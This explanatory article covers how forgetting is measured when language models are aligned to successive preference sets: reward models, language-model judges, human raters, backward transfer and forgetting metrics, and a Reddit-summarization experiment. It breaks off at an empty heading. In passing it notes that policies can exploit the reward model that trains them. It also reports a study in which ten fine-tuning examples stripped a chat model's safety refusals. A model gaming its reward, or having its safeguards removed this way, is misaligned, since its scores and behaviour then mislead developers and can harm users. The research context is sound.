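# Measuring forgetting in continually aligned language models: reward models, language-model judges and human raters

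## Continual alignment and the three ways of scoring it

Continual alignment is the training of a language model on one set of human preferences after another, usually without full access to the earlier sets. A large language model first learns to predict the words of a vast body of text (pre-training), then to carry out requests (instruction tuning). In alignment, developers then adjust its responses towards what people approve of. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for repeating alignment: social values shift, and developers may want to add groups of people or kinds of value that the first round left out. Retraining on all the old and new data each time takes a great deal of time and computing, and *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) adds that it raises concerns about data privacy.

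The main risk of training a model on tasks in sequence is forgetting, a fall in performance on an earlier task after training on a later one. For example, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may refuse them less often after it is trained to write summaries. Researchers measure forgetting by scoring the model's responses to the earlier task before and after the later training. They use a learned reward model, a general language model acting as a judge, or human raters, and the results do not always agree.

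### From human choices to a trained model

Alignment starts from preference data, which consist of a prompt, two or more responses to it, and a record of which response people liked better. *COPR* (2024), a later paper on the method of Zhang and colleagues, describes how crowdworkers built one widely used dataset, HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"). For one part of the dataset, they asked a model for advice or help in open-ended conversations and picked the more helpful of its responses. For the other part, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. These data record which of the available responses a worker picked, but not what the best possible response would have been.

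A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is usually a language model with an extra output, which gives a score *r* to a prompt *x* together with a response. For each human comparison, training lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, in which σ of the difference between two responses' scores is the probability that a person prefers the first to the second. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response is two points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A score of 3 therefore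 means little by itself, and a point on one reward model's scale need not equal a point on another's. *COPR* rescales its scores to run from 0 to 1 before averaging them, but this doesn't guarantee that equal scores mean the same thing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the policy, which is the language model treated as a rule that gives each response a probability. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example responses, then collect comparisons and fit the reward model. The policy then writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The Kullback-Leibler term, a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, limits the drift. The procedure is awkward to repeat because, as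 *COPR* points out, the fine-tuned model, the reward model and the policy all need updating when preferences change.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, beyond the gap already present in a frozen reference copy of the model. The logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference copy's replaces the reward, and the logistic loss stays the same. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, call DPO the standard method for alignment from a fixed dataset. Its loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes, and *COPR* argues that this encourages overfitting when the same few old examples are replayed repeatedly. When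 alignment happens in several stages, researchers must also choose which model to use as the reference. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, use the checkpoint (the saved state of the policy) from the end of the previous stage, so each stage's drift is measured from that point.

### A sequence of tasks

One example is the sequence of tasks that Zhang and colleagues built from existing datasets. The policy first learns to give helpful and harmless answers to questions, then to summarize Reddit posts, then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Each stage starts from the final checkpoint of the previous one. After the last stage, the researchers test the policy on all three tasks. If its answers to questions score lower than they did right after the first stage, the policy has forgotten something, at least by the scoring method used.

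Researchers call this sequence task-incremental. The term comes from work on image classifiers, where *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) defined it by what the model receives at test time. In task-incremental learning, the experimenter always tells the model which task it faces, while in domain-incremental learning the model isn't told and doesn't have to work it out. The alignment experiments follow a simpler definition from *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021), in which task-incremental learning involves clearly distinct tasks and domain-incremental learning involves the same task in changing contexts. For their domain-incremental sequence, Zhang and colleagues split the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which covers 18 subject areas such as baking and physics, into three groups of subjects, so the policy does the same kind of work throughout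 and only the subject changes.

The distinction between the two schemes is not sharp. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that experimenters could in theory run any sequence under either scheme, and a prompt that ends with a request to summarize a post already identifies the task. The number of evaluators matters more for measurement. Zhang and colleagues score all three groups of SHP subjects with one reward model, but they use a different scoring model for each task in the other sequence. An average over answers, summaries and film reviews therefore combines three scales, unlike an average over SHP subjects such as baking and physics.

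Forgetting an earlier preference also differs from the alignment tax, which is the loss of other abilities that comes with preference training. A policy has forgotten if it answers questions less well after learning to write film reviews, whereas a decline in its French translation from the level before any alignment is part of the tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on the helpful and harmless data and tracked its other abilities. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. They regard the tax as a form of catastrophic forgetting, and the mechanism may well be the same.

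The alignment tax and the gain from alignment still need to be recorded separately. Kim and colleagues calculate the tax as the average score on general benchmarks before alignment minus the average after it. They calculate the gain as the rise in the share of held-out preference pairs for which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. A model's benchmark average could fall while that share stays the same.

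Experiments on forgetting usually compare a new method with some standard alternatives. Sequential training moves from one dataset to the next without trying to prevent forgetting. Experience replay mixes a small sample of earlier training data into later training. Zhang and colleagues replayed 1% of the old data in 2023, and *COPR* used 5% in its main comparison in 2024. Retraining on all data is not continual, because it starts over with old and new examples together. *COPR* treats plain sequential training as the lower bound and retraining as the upper bound.

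Training without replay does not always cause forgetting, and replay does not always prevent it. Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first to follow instructions and then to be honest, with no replay, and its instruction-following improved during the second stage. The share of test pairs on which it favoured the chosen response more strongly than the base model did rose from 85.1% to 87.8%. Following instructions and being honest require much the same qualities in a response. The researchers did find losses when they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness on the HH-RLHF data, whichever goal came first. How well replay works also depends on how much there is to remember. Lin and colleagues replayed about 400 million tokens (word pieces) of pre-training text, four times the amount of their RLHF data, but this covered only about 0.03% of the model's original pre-training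 data.

### What each measure takes in and puts out

A reward model used as a measure takes a prompt and one response and outputs a number. Once trained, it takes little compute to run, so it is well suited to tracking a policy during training. Zhang and colleagues ran all three of their tests every 50 training steps. Evaluators prefer a reference reward model, one that the policy did not train against, because a policy can learn to exploit the model that rewards it. But a reference model may be only partly independent. SteamSHP, which scores answers to questions in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, was trained on SHP and on the same HH-RLHF collection that supplied the policy's training data.

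A reward model's standard of quality comes from the people who made the original comparisons, under the instructions they had at the time. The standard is even narrower in the film-review task, where the evaluator is DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier trained to tell positive text from negative. The task was to write positive continuations, and the classifier measures only that, so a glowing review that makes no sense could presumably score well.

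A language-model judge takes written instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and outputs scores or a choice. Researchers use these to calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one system's response to another's. *COPR* had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, rate two responses side by side from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety. It then repeated the rating with the order reversed, because judges have biases, including a tendency to score a response differently depending on its position. In the paper's example, the question is why the emperor Nero was so evil, and one response denies that he was. GPT-4 gave that response 3 for correctness when it came second and 4 when it came first.

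Each judgement requires a call to a large model, which costs more than running a small reward model but far less than paying a person. Researchers need no new preference data and can change the criteria by rewriting the judge's instructions. The standard of quality is harder to trace, because it comes partly from whoever wrote the instructions and partly from the judge's developer, whose training data and choices are often not public.

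Human raters receive guidelines along with the same prompts and responses, and give a preference, a tie or a rating. They are the slowest and most expensive of the three. Zhang and colleagues cite the expense as a reason the field turned to AI feedback, but give no figures. The standard comes from the raters and whoever recruited and instructed them, so a different group might judge differently. *COPR* warns that its preference data come from particular groups, such as native speakers of English, and may not suit everyone.

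The label "human evaluation" does not show that people judged independently. *COPR* reports that its human assessment "is modified based on the results of the GPT-4 assessment". Its human raters scored as ties some comparisons that GPT-4 had counted as wins for the new method, but otherwise they broadly agreed with GPT-4. If the raters began from GPT-4's results, as the wording suggests, their agreement with it is weak evidence that either was right.

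### Text overlap, and the missing answer key

Many experiments report text-overlap scores alongside these measures. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the short word sequences in a model's text also occur in a reference text, usually written by a person, and penalizes output that is too short. ROUGE, which comes from summarization, measures how much of the reference text reappears in the model's. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Zhang and colleagues list BLEU-4 (sequences of up to four words) and ROUGE-L among their measures of "naturalness", along with METEOR, a related score that also matches word stems and synonyms.

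Overlap scores take almost no compute, give the same text the same result every time, and do not depend on a learned model of preference. They can help detect when a policy's rewards rise while its text looks less and less like human writing. However, they are poor measures of quality in open-ended tasks, because good answers can use very different words. For example, two good answers to a question about garden slugs could have hardly a word in common if one recommends mulch and the other beer traps.

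Forgetting on multiple-choice questions can be measured by counting a model's correct answers before and after training. A request for advice, a summary or a film review has no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge the response. The measure of forgetting is then essentially the difference between a judgement made before training and one made after, so it depends on the evaluator twice.

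If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, both scores are too high but the difference between them is still correct. An error distorts the difference when it varies with something the later training changed. For example, if training on film reviews makes the policy's answers to questions longer and slightly less accurate, an evaluator that favours length could record an improvement where a careful expert would record forgetting.

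Bhandari and colleagues take fixed pairs of responses from the test data and calculate how probable the policy makes each one, so no new text has to be judged. This gives the same result every time and needs no judge beyond the people who labelled the pairs, but it shows only which of two given texts the policy favours, and the policy might write neither. The result also depends on the choice of calculation. In one experiment, they trained for helpfulness and then for harmlessness on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. After the second stage, the share of helpfulness pairs on which the policy improved on the base model had fallen from 67.3% to 57.4%, while the average size of the improvement had risen from 0.62 to 1.23. They take the falling share as the clearer evidence that helpfulness had suffered. A further calculation, which corrects for response length and compares the two stages directly, gave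 an almost even result, with 51.3% of the pairs better than before.

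## How forgetting is calculated from a table of scores

Researchers calculate forgetting from a table of each checkpoint's scores on each task. They save a checkpoint after training on task k and run it on the test set of task j, and its average score is the entry a(k,j). *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced the table for image classifiers, where each entry was the share of test images labelled correctly. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to alignment by replacing accuracy with a preference score between 0 and 1. A win rate or an average human rating would also work, as long as the prompts, the scoring instructions and any opposing system stay the same for every checkpoint.

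The table below uses made-up scores for the sequence of questions, summaries and film reviews.

| Checkpoint | Questions (task 1) | Summaries (task 2) | Film reviews (task 3) | Average of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.80 | | | 0.80 |
| After task 2 | 0.84 | 0.70 | | 0.77 |
| After task 3 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Each row of the table gives the scores for one checkpoint, and each column shows how the score on one task changes as training continues. The policy's question-answering score was 0.80 after the first stage, rose to 0.84 after training on summarization, and fell to 0.76 after training on film reviews.

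### Four ways to summarize the table

Average accuracy (AA) is the mean of a row:

AA(k) = [a(k,1) + a(k,2) + … + a(k,k)] / k

After the third stage it is (0.76 + 0.66 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.69. Researchers keep the name even when the scores are not accuracies. Average incremental accuracy (AIA), a name that comes from *iCaRL* (2016), a paper on image classifiers, is the mean of the average accuracies so far:

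AIA(k) = [AA(1) + AA(2) + … + AA(k)] / k

In the example this is (0.80 + 0.77 + 0.69) / 3, or about 0.75. Two policies with the same final average can differ on this measure if one scored higher at earlier stages. Neither figure isolates forgetting, because a low average can come from either poor learning or later loss.

Backward transfer (BWT), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined in the same paper, compares the latest score on each earlier task with the score right after the policy learned it:

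BWT(k) = average of [a(k,j) − a(j,j)] over the earlier tasks j = 1, …, k−1

The score on questions fell from 0.80 to 0.76 and the score on summaries fell from 0.70 to 0.66, so BWT is −0.04. A negative value indicates forgetting. The calculation excludes film reviews because the model has not yet been trained on anything after them.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a forgetting measure (FM) that starts from the best past score instead:

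FM(k) = average of [best past score on task j − a(k,j)] over j = 1, …, k−1

The best past score on a task is the highest score from any checkpoint before the current one. Subtracting the current score from the best past score gives 0.84 − 0.76 = 0.08 for questions and 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04 for summaries. The forgetting measure is the average of these differences, 0.06. Here a positive value indicates forgetting.

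The two results differ because learning to summarize improved the policy's answers to questions, and learning from the film reviews then worsened them by more than that gain. BWT compares the final 0.76 with the original 0.80, while the forgetting measure compares it with the peak of 0.84. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task with successive scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3 by their measure, but only 0.2 if measured from the first score. The score right after learning is always one of the past scores, so the forgetting measure can never be smaller than BWT with its sign reversed. The two match in size when no old task improved before it declined. The forgetting measure can also be negative if the policy now does better on old tasks than it ever did before; Zhang and colleagues report −0.006 for one version of their method.

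BWT suits a developer who wants to know whether performance on an old task has dropped since training on it ended. The forgetting measure is more useful to someone who could have stopped earlier and kept the better checkpoint. It is also more sensitive to noise, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to have been raised by chance. Suppose the policy's quality never changes, but each score carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over many repetitions of the experiment, BWT would average zero, while the forgetting measure would average about 0.01 with two earlier checkpoints and about 0.03 with ten.

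### Measured change and true change

All four figures treat the scores as if they were the quality of the responses. Let q(k,j) stand for the true quality of checkpoint k on task j, meaning the average score that the people whose preferences matter would give after careful judgement, on the same scale as the evaluator's. Let e(k,j) be the evaluator's error, the amount by which its average score exceeds the true one. Then

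a(k,j) = q(k,j) + e(k,j)

and subtracting the score right after learning from the latest score gives

a(k,j) − a(j,j) = [q(k,j) − q(j,j)] + [e(k,j) − e(j,j)]

The measured change equals the true change plus the change in the evaluator's error. This holds for any evaluator, because it follows from the definition of the error. The same measured fall, from 0.80 to 0.76 on questions, is therefore compatible with very different histories:

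| Error after task 1 | Error after task 3 | True quality | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.75 to 0.71 | −0.04 |
| +0.05 | +0.12 | 0.75 to 0.64 | −0.11 |
| +0.05 | −0.01 | 0.75 to 0.77 | +0.02 |

In the first row, the error is constant, so it cancels out. In the second, the evaluator gives higher scores for something the policy's answers gained from the film reviews, such as length, so the true loss is almost three times the measured loss. In the last row, the evaluator marks answers down for their new style, so an improvement looks like forgetting.

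An evaluator can agree well with people on a fixed set of responses and still measure forgetting badly, because later training changes the kind of responses the policy produces. A single accuracy figure does not show how the evaluator's error changes with the policy's style.

An evaluator's error can also change when the style of the responses stays the same. If its scores rise and fall only half as much as true quality, a true loss of 0.10 will appear as 0.05. This is common near the top of a bounded scale, where better responses have little room to score higher.

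The identity also holds for averages, so measured BWT is true BWT plus the average change in the evaluator's error across the old tasks. When two training methods are compared, this change cancels if both methods alter the policy's style in the same way. But if one method keeps answers short and the other lets them grow, part of the apparent advantage may come from the change in the evaluator's error.

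### How much there was to forget

A policy that learned nothing from a task has nothing to lose from it later, and its BWT on that task would be about zero. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) therefore reports average learning accuracy alongside BWT. This is the mean of the scores right after learning, a(1,1), a(2,2) and so on, and in the example it is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.65) / 3, or about 0.72. The figures fit together exactly:

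average accuracy = average learning accuracy + BWT × (k−1)/k

With three tasks, 0.717 − 0.04 × 2/3 gives the final average of 0.69.

With the equation, a reader can work out average learning accuracy from published results. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 tasks in turn, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data and no protection against forgetting, average accuracy was 0.53 and BWT was −0.08. With five passes, they were 0.43 and −0.40. Average learning accuracy must have risen from about 0.61 to about 0.81. The extra passes taught the network each task much better, but it then lost about five times as much accuracy. In the same experiment, giving every task its own small network brought BWT to zero, as expected, but average accuracy after one pass was only 0.56. A shared network with a separate input layer for each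 task reached 0.76, with a BWT of −0.02.

Chaudhry and colleagues call the failure to learn a new task intransigence. They measure it as the score of a reference model trained on all the data together, minus the score of the sequentially trained model right after it learned the task. If the reference model would score 0.75 on film reviews, the policy's 0.65 means an intransigence of 0.10. Methods that hold a model close to its old behaviour tend to reduce forgetting but increase intransigence, so reporting only forgetting can make a method look good even if it learns new tasks poorly.

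The starting level also complicates comparisons between models. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained several open models on five tasks in a row, from text simplification to headline writing, and tracked their general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It expressed forgetting as a percentage of the initial score, averaged over the five stages. By this measure, the 1.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ forgot 9.5% and the 7.1-billion version forgot 18.4%, which suggests that larger models forget more.

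MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The small model went from 27.2% to 23.8%, and the large one from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both finished near the level of guessing, but the large model started further above it. Luo and colleagues offer this higher starting point as a possible explanation for its larger drop. It can't explain everything, because Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B with additional training on varied instructions, started slightly higher than LLaMA (39.3% against 37.3%) and still kept more, ending at 29.9% against 24.1%.

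### Losses that gains conceal

A policy can forget answers even when its average score stays the same. Suppose it answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly both before and after a stage of training. It may now miss 12 questions it used to answer correctly and answer 12 new ones correctly instead. A user who relied on one of the lost answers is worse off.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, ICLR 2026) counts changes in each direction separately. Forgetting is the share of items that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right. The change in average accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting. In the example, both are 12%, so the change is zero.

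Some of these movements come from guessing. If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know, its 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky right ones, since a guess is three times as likely to be wrong as right. When it guesses again after training, some of the lucky answers will turn wrong with no loss of knowledge. For a test with c options, the formula for this expected share is

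chance forgetting = [(1 − accuracy before) / (c − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

In this example the correction is (0.30 / 3) × 0.30 = 0.03, so 9 of the 12 lost items remain as forgetting beyond chance. The paper's own example does not match its formula. For a fall from 80% to 70% on four options, the example gives about 6%, but the formula gives 8%. The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. Two successive checkpoints share most of what they have learned, so they may well repeat a guess, and then the formula subtracts too much. The researchers compared the corrected figures with a stricter count, which included only items whose results agreed across two runs, and the two were highly correlated.

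Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 pairs of models, each a model before and after further training, on close to 100 sub-benchmarks. They called forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20% and high above 20%. Additional pre-training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and brought little improvement elsewhere. Instruction tuning also caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in culture and general knowledge, but it improved mathematics. Training base models to reason step by step caused similar losses and larger gains. The researchers attributed much of these gains to better instruction following.

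Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning training on top of instruction-tuned models changed little in either direction when the datasets were small. Large datasets gave mixed results, with more forgetting where the data covered only a narrow field such as code. There was no systematic difference between training on example solutions and reinforcement learning. Larger models generally forgot less, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues had found. The models in the two studies were trained very differently, and Harmon and colleagues used released models, whose developers had presumably taken some care to preserve general ability.

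Counting individual items also showed more forgetting than the drop in average accuracy did. For models with extra training on code, some categories went from low forgetting by average accuracy to moderate forgetting by item count. Since the tests cover knowledge from pre-training, most of these losses would count as alignment tax if preference training had caused them. The tests do not measure how well a policy keeps an earlier preference.

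The same method could be useful for preferences. Open-ended responses can't be counted as right or wrong, but researchers can keep the score for each prompt and report the average fall separately from the average rise. They would need a baseline, because a policy that samples its words writes a different response each time. Scoring two sets of responses from the same checkpoint shows how much to expect the scores to change without any training.

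### Changes of format and spurious forgetting

A model may give a correct answer in a form that the scoring misses. Harmon and colleagues found this with the code-trained models. Forgetting looked large when they used a chat-style prompt without examples, but considerably smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples. Some models put the correct answer in a code variable, where a program looking for a letter could not find it. When a language model extracted the answers instead, one mathematics model's extreme result became less extreme, but the overall trends stayed the same. In terms of the identity, the evaluator's error changed but the policy's knowledge did not.

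Other losses are real in the model's behaviour but easy to reverse. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a fall in performance spurious forgetting if the underlying knowledge remains. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, then on questions about them, and finally on material about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the final stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to 96%, even when they retrained the model from the end of the final stage. The retraining questions did not contain the test answers, so the model must have kept them.

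Zheng and colleagues also ran a safety experiment, which is closer to alignment. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples meant to make it absolutely obedient, and its safety score, the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful response, fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning the model on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This suggests that the earlier safety training had survived, but the evidence is weaker than in the biography experiment because refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples might teach it to a model with no safety training. Fine-tuning such a model on the same ten refusals would test this. The recovered model might also refuse harmless requests, which the safety score does not measure.

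Lost performance can partly recover without further training on the old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on two groups of fictional people, with a separate list of home towns, employers and other details for each group. They then trained it only on new people whose details came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and then slowly declined.

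According to their analysis, the new training first pushed the network's representations of all the facts in one direction, towards answers from the second list. This hid the facts about the first group without erasing them. Once the network had learned the new people individually, the shared push made it harder to tell them apart, and training reversed much of it. Smaller changes to individual facts kept building up and caused the slow decline. Subtracting the shared shift from the network's outputs removed the collapse but not the slow decline.

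Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model. Recall of the old facts recovered when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly assigned employers, but not when they concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer. In both cases, removing the largest component of each weight update restored most of the old facts, so even when recall did not recover, the model had mostly lost access to the facts rather than the facts themselves. The study tested only factual recall in one pretrained model, so whether a preference for polite or cautious answers behaves the same way is an open question.

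Given these results, a low entry a(2,1) in a score table could mean that developers stopped the second stage at the bottom of a temporary collapse, and a few hundred more steps might have raised it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested testing more often than once per task, which turns each column of the table into a learning curve. The curve would show a collapse and recovery, but not how much the model has retained at its lowest point. To measure that, researchers need to run a recovery test like the one with the biographies or examine the model's internals. *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning (2021)* does something similar for image classifiers. After the last task, it freezes every layer except the final one, retrains that layer on all the data, and compares the result with a network trained on everything at once.

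*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a method for telling the two kinds of loss apart during training. The method classes forgetting as spurious if the model's internal representations of an old task have barely changed but the first tokens of its output no longer fit the task. Wang reports that it is right in 86% to 91% of cases. The cut-offs come from Wang's own experiments, which included classifying short texts, so they may not carry over to open-ended responses.

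A policy that has stopped refusing dangerous requests is unsafe for users even if ten examples would repair it, so the score before the repair is the right measure of its current behaviour. The recovery test helps in deciding what to do next, because a handful of examples may restore access to knowledge the model still has, while replacing lost knowledge may require the old dataset.

### Falls that developers intended

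A lower score on an old task may also be an intended result of the new training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato noted that the same input can appear in two tasks and require a different output in each, and they gave their model a label that identified the task. Alignment prompts often lack such a label. If people first preferred detailed answers and now prefer short ones, a policy that has learned the new preference will score worse on the old test set, and BWT will be negative even if the evaluator is accurate about the old preference.

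Some of the qualities measured are undesirable. Luo and colleagues tracked social bias through five stages of training, using pairs of sentences in which one expresses a stereotype, and found that the models' preference for the stereotypes weakened. Subtracting the later score from the earlier one would give a positive number, just as it would if the models had lost a useful ability.

Researchers can deal with this by dividing the old test set before the new training starts. A lower score counts as forgetting on prompts where the old preference still applies. Where a new preference has replaced it, they should score the responses by the new standard, and a policy that still does well by the old one has probably failed to learn. A person has to decide which preferences still hold, and this can be difficult. For example, a policy that learns to refuse requests for help with poisoning someone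 should score lower on a test that rewards compliance with those requests. If it also refuses to say which garden plants are poisonous to dogs, it has lost some of the helpfulness its developers wanted to keep.

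## Continual-alignment experiments scored by reward models

Early experiments on continual alignment used reward models to fill in the score table. In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts from one forum and then posts from many others. A separate reward model scored its summaries after each stage. This is about the simplest case, with one old task and one evaluator.

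### Two groups of Reddit posts

The posts come from TL;DR, a dataset in which each post has a summary written by a person. The first task covers the forum r/relationships (3,539 test posts), and the second covers 28 other categories such as books, travel and cooking (3,014 test posts). During the second stage, the policy has no access to data from the first.

The policy is the small version of GPT-2. It is trained with a reward model, a larger GPT-2 with 1.3 billion parameters, which learns first from human comparisons of relationship summaries, then from comparisons of the other summaries. The reward model can also forget, since its accuracy on test comparisons from the first set fell from 74.4% to 69.7% after plain training on the second. It fell only to 72.0% when the researchers limited changes to the weights that mattered most for the first set.

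The reference reward model has 6.7 billion parameters and learned from all the comparisons together. It gave the higher score to the summary people preferred in 76.2% of test pairs about relationships and 75.9% of the other test pairs, so its choice differed from the human one about a quarter of the time. Random errors largely cancel in an average over thousands of posts, but a systematic bias would not. Like SteamSHP, the reference model is only partly independent of the reward model that trains the policy, because it learned from the same human comparisons.

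Zhang and colleagues measure forgetting with what they call the score forgetting ratio (SFR). If R(k,j) is the average reference score of checkpoint k on task j, then

SFR = R(1,1) − R(2,1)

Despite its name, SFR is a difference, not a ratio. With only two tasks, there is one old task and one earlier checkpoint, so SFR equals the forgetting measure and also equals BWT with its sign reversed.

The paper compares PPO with a new method, continual proximal policy optimization (CPPO). PPO treats every summary that the policy samples during training alike. CPPO gives each summary two weights, one for how strongly the policy learns from it and one for a penalty that holds the policy to its earlier behaviour:

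penalty = (log new probability − log old probability)²

CPPO raises both the learning weight and the penalty weight for a summary with a high reward and a high probability. If one is high and the other is low, it raises the learning weight and lowers the penalty weight. If both are low, it treats the summary as noise and lowers both weights. "High" and "low" mean at least 0.85 standard deviations above or below the average, and all other summaries keep the standard weights. One version of CPPO sets the weights by a fixed rule, and the other learns them.

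| Summaries by | Relationships, after task 1 | SFR | Both tasks, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.629 | 0.080 | 2.612 |
| PPO, retrained on all data | 2.629 | 0.061 | 2.666 |
| CPPO, fixed rule | 3.020 | −0.164 | 3.099 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.180 | −0.161 | 3.207 |
| ChatGPT | 3.298 | | 3.242 |
| People | 2.958 | | 2.903 |

After training on the other subjects, PPO's score on relationship posts fell by 0.080, while the score of CPPO with learned weights rose by 0.161, which the researchers describe as backward transfer. CPPO finished 0.595 points ahead of PPO across both tasks, but it already led by 0.551 after the first task, when there was nothing to forget. Its final advantage therefore came mainly from better learning rather than better retention, a distinction that the final scores alone don't show.

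PPO retrained on all the data scored well below CPPO, so retraining was not an upper bound in this experiment. The researchers attribute the gap to PPO's instability during training. They also warn that both methods can over-optimize if trained long enough.

### A higher reward with less word overlap

Zhang and colleagues say they measure forgetting with ROUGE as well as with the reference score, but their results give a forgetting figure only for the reference score. The ROUGE figure for the old task can be worked out from the others. For CPPO with learned weights, ROUGE was 0.220 on relationship posts after the first stage. After the second, it was 0.164 on the other posts and 0.179 on the whole test set. If the last figure is a plain average over all 6,553 posts, and x is the missing score on relationship posts, then

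(3,539 × x + 3,014 × 0.164) / 6,553 = 0.179

and x is about 0.192. ROUGE on the old task therefore fell by about 0.028 while the reward score rose by 0.161. The assumption about averaging seems sound, because the same weights reproduce the final reward scores of all the methods to within about 0.02.

By the same calculation, PPO's ROUGE on relationship posts fell only slightly, from 0.196 to 0.191. Of the 13 reinforcement-learning methods compared, the two versions of CPPO had the largest falls in ROUGE and the largest gains in reward. PPO with a reward model that had no protection against forgetting did worst by reward, losing 0.144 points, but its ROUGE rose the most, from 0.196 to about 0.216.

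These reversals could be noise. The reported spread of CPPO's first ROUGE score is ±0.040, which is larger than the entire fall. Changes within a run may vary less than the scores do. This was true of the reward, where CPPO's score after the first task varied by ±0.154 but its SFR by only ±0.008. The paper doesn't report the spread of the change in ROUGE.

A fall in ROUGE also does not necessarily mean that the summaries got worse. ChatGPT had a lower ROUGE score than the policy did before reinforcement learning (0.193 versus 0.237) but a higher reward (3.242 versus 1.498).

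One of the paper's examples shows how ROUGE might fall as a summary improves. A woman writes that her boyfriend spends all his free time with his friends. After the first stage, CPPO's summary mostly copied sentences from her post. After the second, it restated the problem more briefly in new words, and its reward rose from 1.75 to 1.82. The second summary is arguably better, but it would probably share fewer words with one the woman wrote herself.

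The example also gives some idea of how differences in reward relate to summary quality. The unprotected version of PPO produced a muddled summary in which the boyfriend has a boyfriend, and the reference model scored it 1.44. CPPO's clear summary scored 1.82, only 0.38 points higher, so an average change of 0.16 could matter to readers. But 1.82 is also far below the average of 2.958 for human summaries of relationship posts, which makes it hard to judge quality from the score alone.

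### The raters' verdict

Human raters scored summaries of 100 posts on a Likert scale. Human-written summaries averaged 4.900, ChatGPT's 4.760, CPPO's 4.730 and PPO's 4.370. The reference model's scores put the three automatic systems in the same order but place the human-written summaries third, 0.304 points behind CPPO's.

The raters' preference for human summaries over CPPO's is weak evidence by itself. The difference of 0.17 is about one standard error, so another 100 posts might reverse it. The evidence for CPPO's lead over PPO is stronger, with a reported p-value of 0.037. The ratings therefore support the reward model's ranking of CPPO above PPO, but not its ranking of CPPO above the human summaries.

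That second claim bears on forgetting because CPPO already scored higher than the human-written summaries on relationship posts before the second stage began (3.180 against 2.958). Its apparent gain of 0.161 then moved it further into a range where the human ratings don't confirm that a higher score means a better summary. The reference model's higher scores may reflect a real improvement, such as clearer wording. They may also reflect some other feature that ChatGPT's and CPPO's summaries share and human-written ones lack.

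There are two further reasons for caution. First, the raters judged new policies trained from GPT-2 XL, which is much larger than the small GPT-2 used for the reward-scored policies in the table. Second, the raters did not compare summaries from before and after the second stage, so their ratings can't show whether a policy was better before that stage.

### Three tasks with three evaluators

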